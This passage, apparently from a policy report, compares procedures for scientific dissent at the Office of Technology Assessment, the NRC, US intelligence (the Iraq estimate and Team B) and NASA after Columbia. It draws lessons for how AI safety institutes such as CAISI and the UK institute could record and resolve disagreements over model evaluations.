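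Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans won control of both chambers. Representative Ron Packard, who argued for closing it, admitted that it had "done a good job" but said other agencies duplicated its work. Critics also commonly complained that its reports often arrived after members had made their decisions. Many Republicans thought OTA gave scientific cover to liberal policies. Before that election, Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so they chaired the House committees that could request studies. Republicans had equal seats on OTA's board but still didn't feel that the agency was theirs too.

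The law that created OTA is still in force, so a founding law for CAISI would not protect it from losing its budget either.

Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute, that a list of options isn't neutral because someone has to decide which questions and effects matter. If an AI institute asked only whether a company should release a model now or next month, it would leave out anyone who thought the company should never have built the model. The EU's Code of Practice posed a harder problem than the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually faced. Its chairs also consulted people with opposed interests, but they then had to write one compulsory list of risks, so some experts were bound to be overruled.

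### Separating promotion from safety

A nuclear regulator has to decide whether a reactor may run, so it can't just list options. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought these jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress passed a law abolishing the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, while a separate agency took over research and development. After that, safety engineers and the staff who promoted nuclear power had different leaders.

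None of the AI bodies has separated the two jobs so completely. The European AI Office does both, and CAISI and the UK institute each share a department with officials whose job is to promote growth. An engineer in any of them may therefore suspect that a decision to play down a finding was made for economic reasons.

Separation doesn't stop experts inside a regulator from disagreeing with each other. The NRC has a formal process for employees who think the agency has adopted a wrong position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the steps:

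1. The employee first discusses the problem informally, usually with a supervisor. A separate process covers objections to documents the agency is still drafting.
2. If this fails, the employee submits a form explaining the agency's position, what is wrong with it and what might happen if nothing changes. The employee can also suggest reviewers. Anyone who wants to stay unidentified can submit the form through a manager who agrees to act for them.
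3. An official has ten business days to screen the form, and may spend another ten looking for an informal solution.
4. Within ten more days, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the employee's list. The chair can't be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. If possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position.
5. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 business days. It should ignore the employee's motives and qualifications.
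6. A senior manager has 30 business days to make a decision and explain it. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
7. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's most senior manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves.

An employee who loses must still carry out the decision but can ask the agency to publish the file. Critics must also explain on the form what would happen if they were ignored, which makes it harder for managers to treat a warning as a vague worry. The main weakness is the sixth step, where the manager who decides normally heads the office that produced the disputed document.

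An employee named Pruett used the process to object to the NRC's approvals for the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The plant's owner had asked to keep running for up to 62 days with one emergency diesel generator out of service. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, management chose three panel members, only one from Pruett's list, and most of the panel sided with management. But the panel made 18 observations about how the agency reached its decision, and suggested clearer guidance on one unusual feature of the owner's request. The Union of Concerned Scientists is an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, so its account may be one-sided.

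Documents from an earlier case show how much control a manager could have. In 2008 an employee objected to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue. Leeds (2008), the head of the reactor office, appointed the three panel members in a memo titled *Ad Hoc Review Panel*. He also wrote the statement of views for the appeal the following July, according to the file that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2010) released. Outsiders can at least use the file to judge the process.

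Some staff have had reason to fear using these procedures. In January 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisals by Renee Pedersen, who had managed its dissent programmes for many years. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) saw the study as evidence that staff were afraid to speak up. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, but the NRC itself acted on the study. Congress required the agency to report on its progress in carrying out the resulting recommendations, and the 2023 procedure cites the study as one reason for its changes. An AI institute could easily copy the form, but staff will use it only if they have seen earlier dissenters keep their jobs and win promotion.

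### Dissents that disappeared

When intelligence analysts disagree, their agencies can record the disagreement in the finding itself. A US National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by several agencies, and any of them can add a dissent. An October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) directed readers immediately afterward to an alternative view from the State Department's intelligence bureau.

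Part of the argument was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Intelligence staff at the State and Energy departments thought the tubes probably weren't for a nuclear programme, but only the State Department's staff also doubted that Iraq had restarted one. Inspectors found no active nuclear programme after the American-led invasion in 2003. The dissenters had been right about the tubes, and the estimate had recorded their view.

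Later documents often left out the experts' disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programs with the published version. The public version omitted the agencies' dissents and used phrases such as "most analysts believe". It also stated as fact that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, where the secret version said "we assess".

Some secret documents also left out the dissents. A Senate inquiry reported in *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure* that two later assessments titled "U.S. analysis" omitted known objections about the tubes. Officials gave one to President Bush in December 2002. He may already have known about the disagreement, because National Journal (2006) reported that a one-page summary he received in early October had mentioned it.

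George Tenet, then the CIA's director, defended the estimate by saying that the agencies "encourage dissent and reflect it in alternative views" (Tenet, 2003). The estimate did reflect dissent, but that was little use to people who saw only the shorter versions. A minister who reads one page about a secret AI evaluation would have the same problem. At the NRC, papers that go to the commissioners should include any significant differing opinions, a simple safeguard that an AI institute could copy.

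### Team B

Another way to test an assessment is to give a rival team the same evidence. In 1975 a board of outside advisers told President Ford that official estimates had understated the growth of Soviet strategic weapons, and proposed a competing analysis. William Colby, then CIA director, put them off. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976.

Team B, the group set up to rival the government's analysts, consisted of three panels. Two studied technical questions, such as the performance of Soviet weapons, and the third studied the Soviet Union's aims. Each panel worked separately from the government analysts and then met them to argue over the drafts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that the technical panels had been useful and that both sides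 had made concessions. There was much less give and take between the analysts and the panel on Soviet aims.

The committee blamed this mainly on the choice of members, who represented only one part of the range of opinion, which made the outcome "predetermined". Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, later wrote that all the panel's members had made careers of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm, according to Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*. The panel also spent much of its time criticising old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one. The intelligence agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous outsiders. One-sided details of the secret exercise then leaked to the press.

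The committee did not judge whose estimate was right. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a review the CIA later released, called Team B's claim that intelligence had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". But it considered the panel's central complaint "close to the mark", because analysts had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. In an introduction to extracts from Team B's report, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults the panel found still weaken American assessments.

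Senator Gary Hart, a member of the committee, thought the exercise had discouraged disagreement. Official estimates already allowed dissent, and he believed that a panel with a mission to argue for the worst case had intimidated analysts with more balanced views. His criticism is a warning for any AI institute that tries to correct its supposed complacency by appointing a panel of only people who expect a catastrophe, though a panel of only sceptics would be just as predictable.

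The subject matter probably contributed too. Two teams can check each other's estimate of a missile's accuracy, but evidence about a government's long-term aims is much easier to interpret in several ways. AI institutes could likewise find rival reviews of a hacking test easier to resolve than rival forecasts of whether people will lose control of AI. Team B also had no advance agreement on what evidence would settle the dispute, which adversarial collaboration requires.

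### Who can stop a launch?

NASA's experts had a more urgent need to be heard, because their managers could launch a spacecraft before a disagreement was settled. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. Engineers studied the strike while the shuttle was in orbit, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they had unclear instructions and little direct contact with the managers in charge.

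NASA had assured the investigators of the 2003 Columbia shuttle accident that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The investigators found instead that organisational barriers had "stifled professional differences of opinion". Safety staff had often accepted serious risks without enough analysis, and had grown used to foam coming loose from the fuel tank because earlier flights had survived it.

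After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, an earlier inquiry had also called for a safety office with independent authority. NASA created an office at headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still depended on money from the projects they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and it was still in place when Columbia was lost.

The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority. Only this body could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, according to the recommendation published by Spaceflight Now. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, in an article by Warwick.

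NASA gave its engineering and safety officials a more formal say after the Columbia inquiry. In June 2006 its chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam breaking off the fuel tank. Their objection reached NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, before the launch, but he overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, though that doesn't show that the two officials were wrong about the risk.

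AI companies don't fund the British or American institute, but the institutes' testers similarly depend on them for access. Neither institute can stop a release, but each could give someone outside the project team the authority to stop the institute's tests. This might have shortened the British cyber test that went wrong in 2026.

### Dissent in the AI institutions

It is unclear whether the UK institute, CAISI or the European AI Office has a written procedure for scientific dissent like the NRC's. Ilott and Leung's account of the UK institute and press profiles of it don't describe one. Staff at all three bodies can use more general routes for complaints. British civil servants can report breaches of their code, which requires honesty and objectivity, to their department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. US law protects federal employees who report illegal acts, gross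 mismanagement or a specific danger to the public. EU officials must report serious wrongdoing.

These routes are mainly for misconduct, so they don't suit most arguments about evidence. A director who decides in good faith that a small rise in novices' success doesn't justify a warning hasn't broken any rule, even if the researcher who ran the test is sure the decision is wrong. The NRC sends allegations of misconduct to investigators and technical disagreements to a panel, so an employee can challenge a finding without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

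Orders to withhold results fall between the two. In 2010 guidance, the White House told agencies to make sure political appointees did not suppress or alter scientific findings, according to a 2019 report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The reported order to CAISI in June 2026 shows how hard such a rule is to apply, since officials can say they are protecting security. It is also unclear how much the guidance now protects CAISI's staff.

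The AI bodies separate findings from advice to different degrees. The UK institute and CAISI mostly report what models can do and leave decisions to others, although the British letter to Burnham was clearly a warning. The European AI Office can't separate the two as easily because it enforces a law. Its scientific panel helps somewhat, since the experts can raise an alert without having to decide on a penalty.

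### Pace and access

These four older cases are well known partly because something went badly wrong. Agencies that settle disagreements quietly rarely prompt an inquiry, so the cases are better evidence of how procedures fail than of how often they fail.

AI institutes also have much less time. The NRC's targets allow 135 business days for a decision, 15 to file an appeal and 77 to resolve it, or about ten and a half months in total, although urgent cases can go faster. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos within a week of the model's announcement. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, so anyone might be able to download a model with a dangerous skill by the time a full NRC-style appeal about that skill ended.

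A shorter version could keep the most useful parts. A researcher who disagreed with a finding could write one page, choose one of two reviewers, and get a written answer from the director within three days. The page would then go to ministers with the finding, and a full review could follow. This would catch fewer mistakes than a 75-day investigation but more than an informal argument.

Even a fast panel would need access to the model. The NRC can inspect a reactor it licenses, and NASA owned its shuttles, but British or American testers could lose access to a model before a dispute ends. A panel might then be unable to repeat the test and have to rely on records kept by the people whose work is in question. Companies agreed not to keep logs of the British tests, so there may be no other record. An institute could reduce this risk by keeping a full record of every test and asking companies,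 before testing starts, for the right to use the model again if its staff dispute the result.
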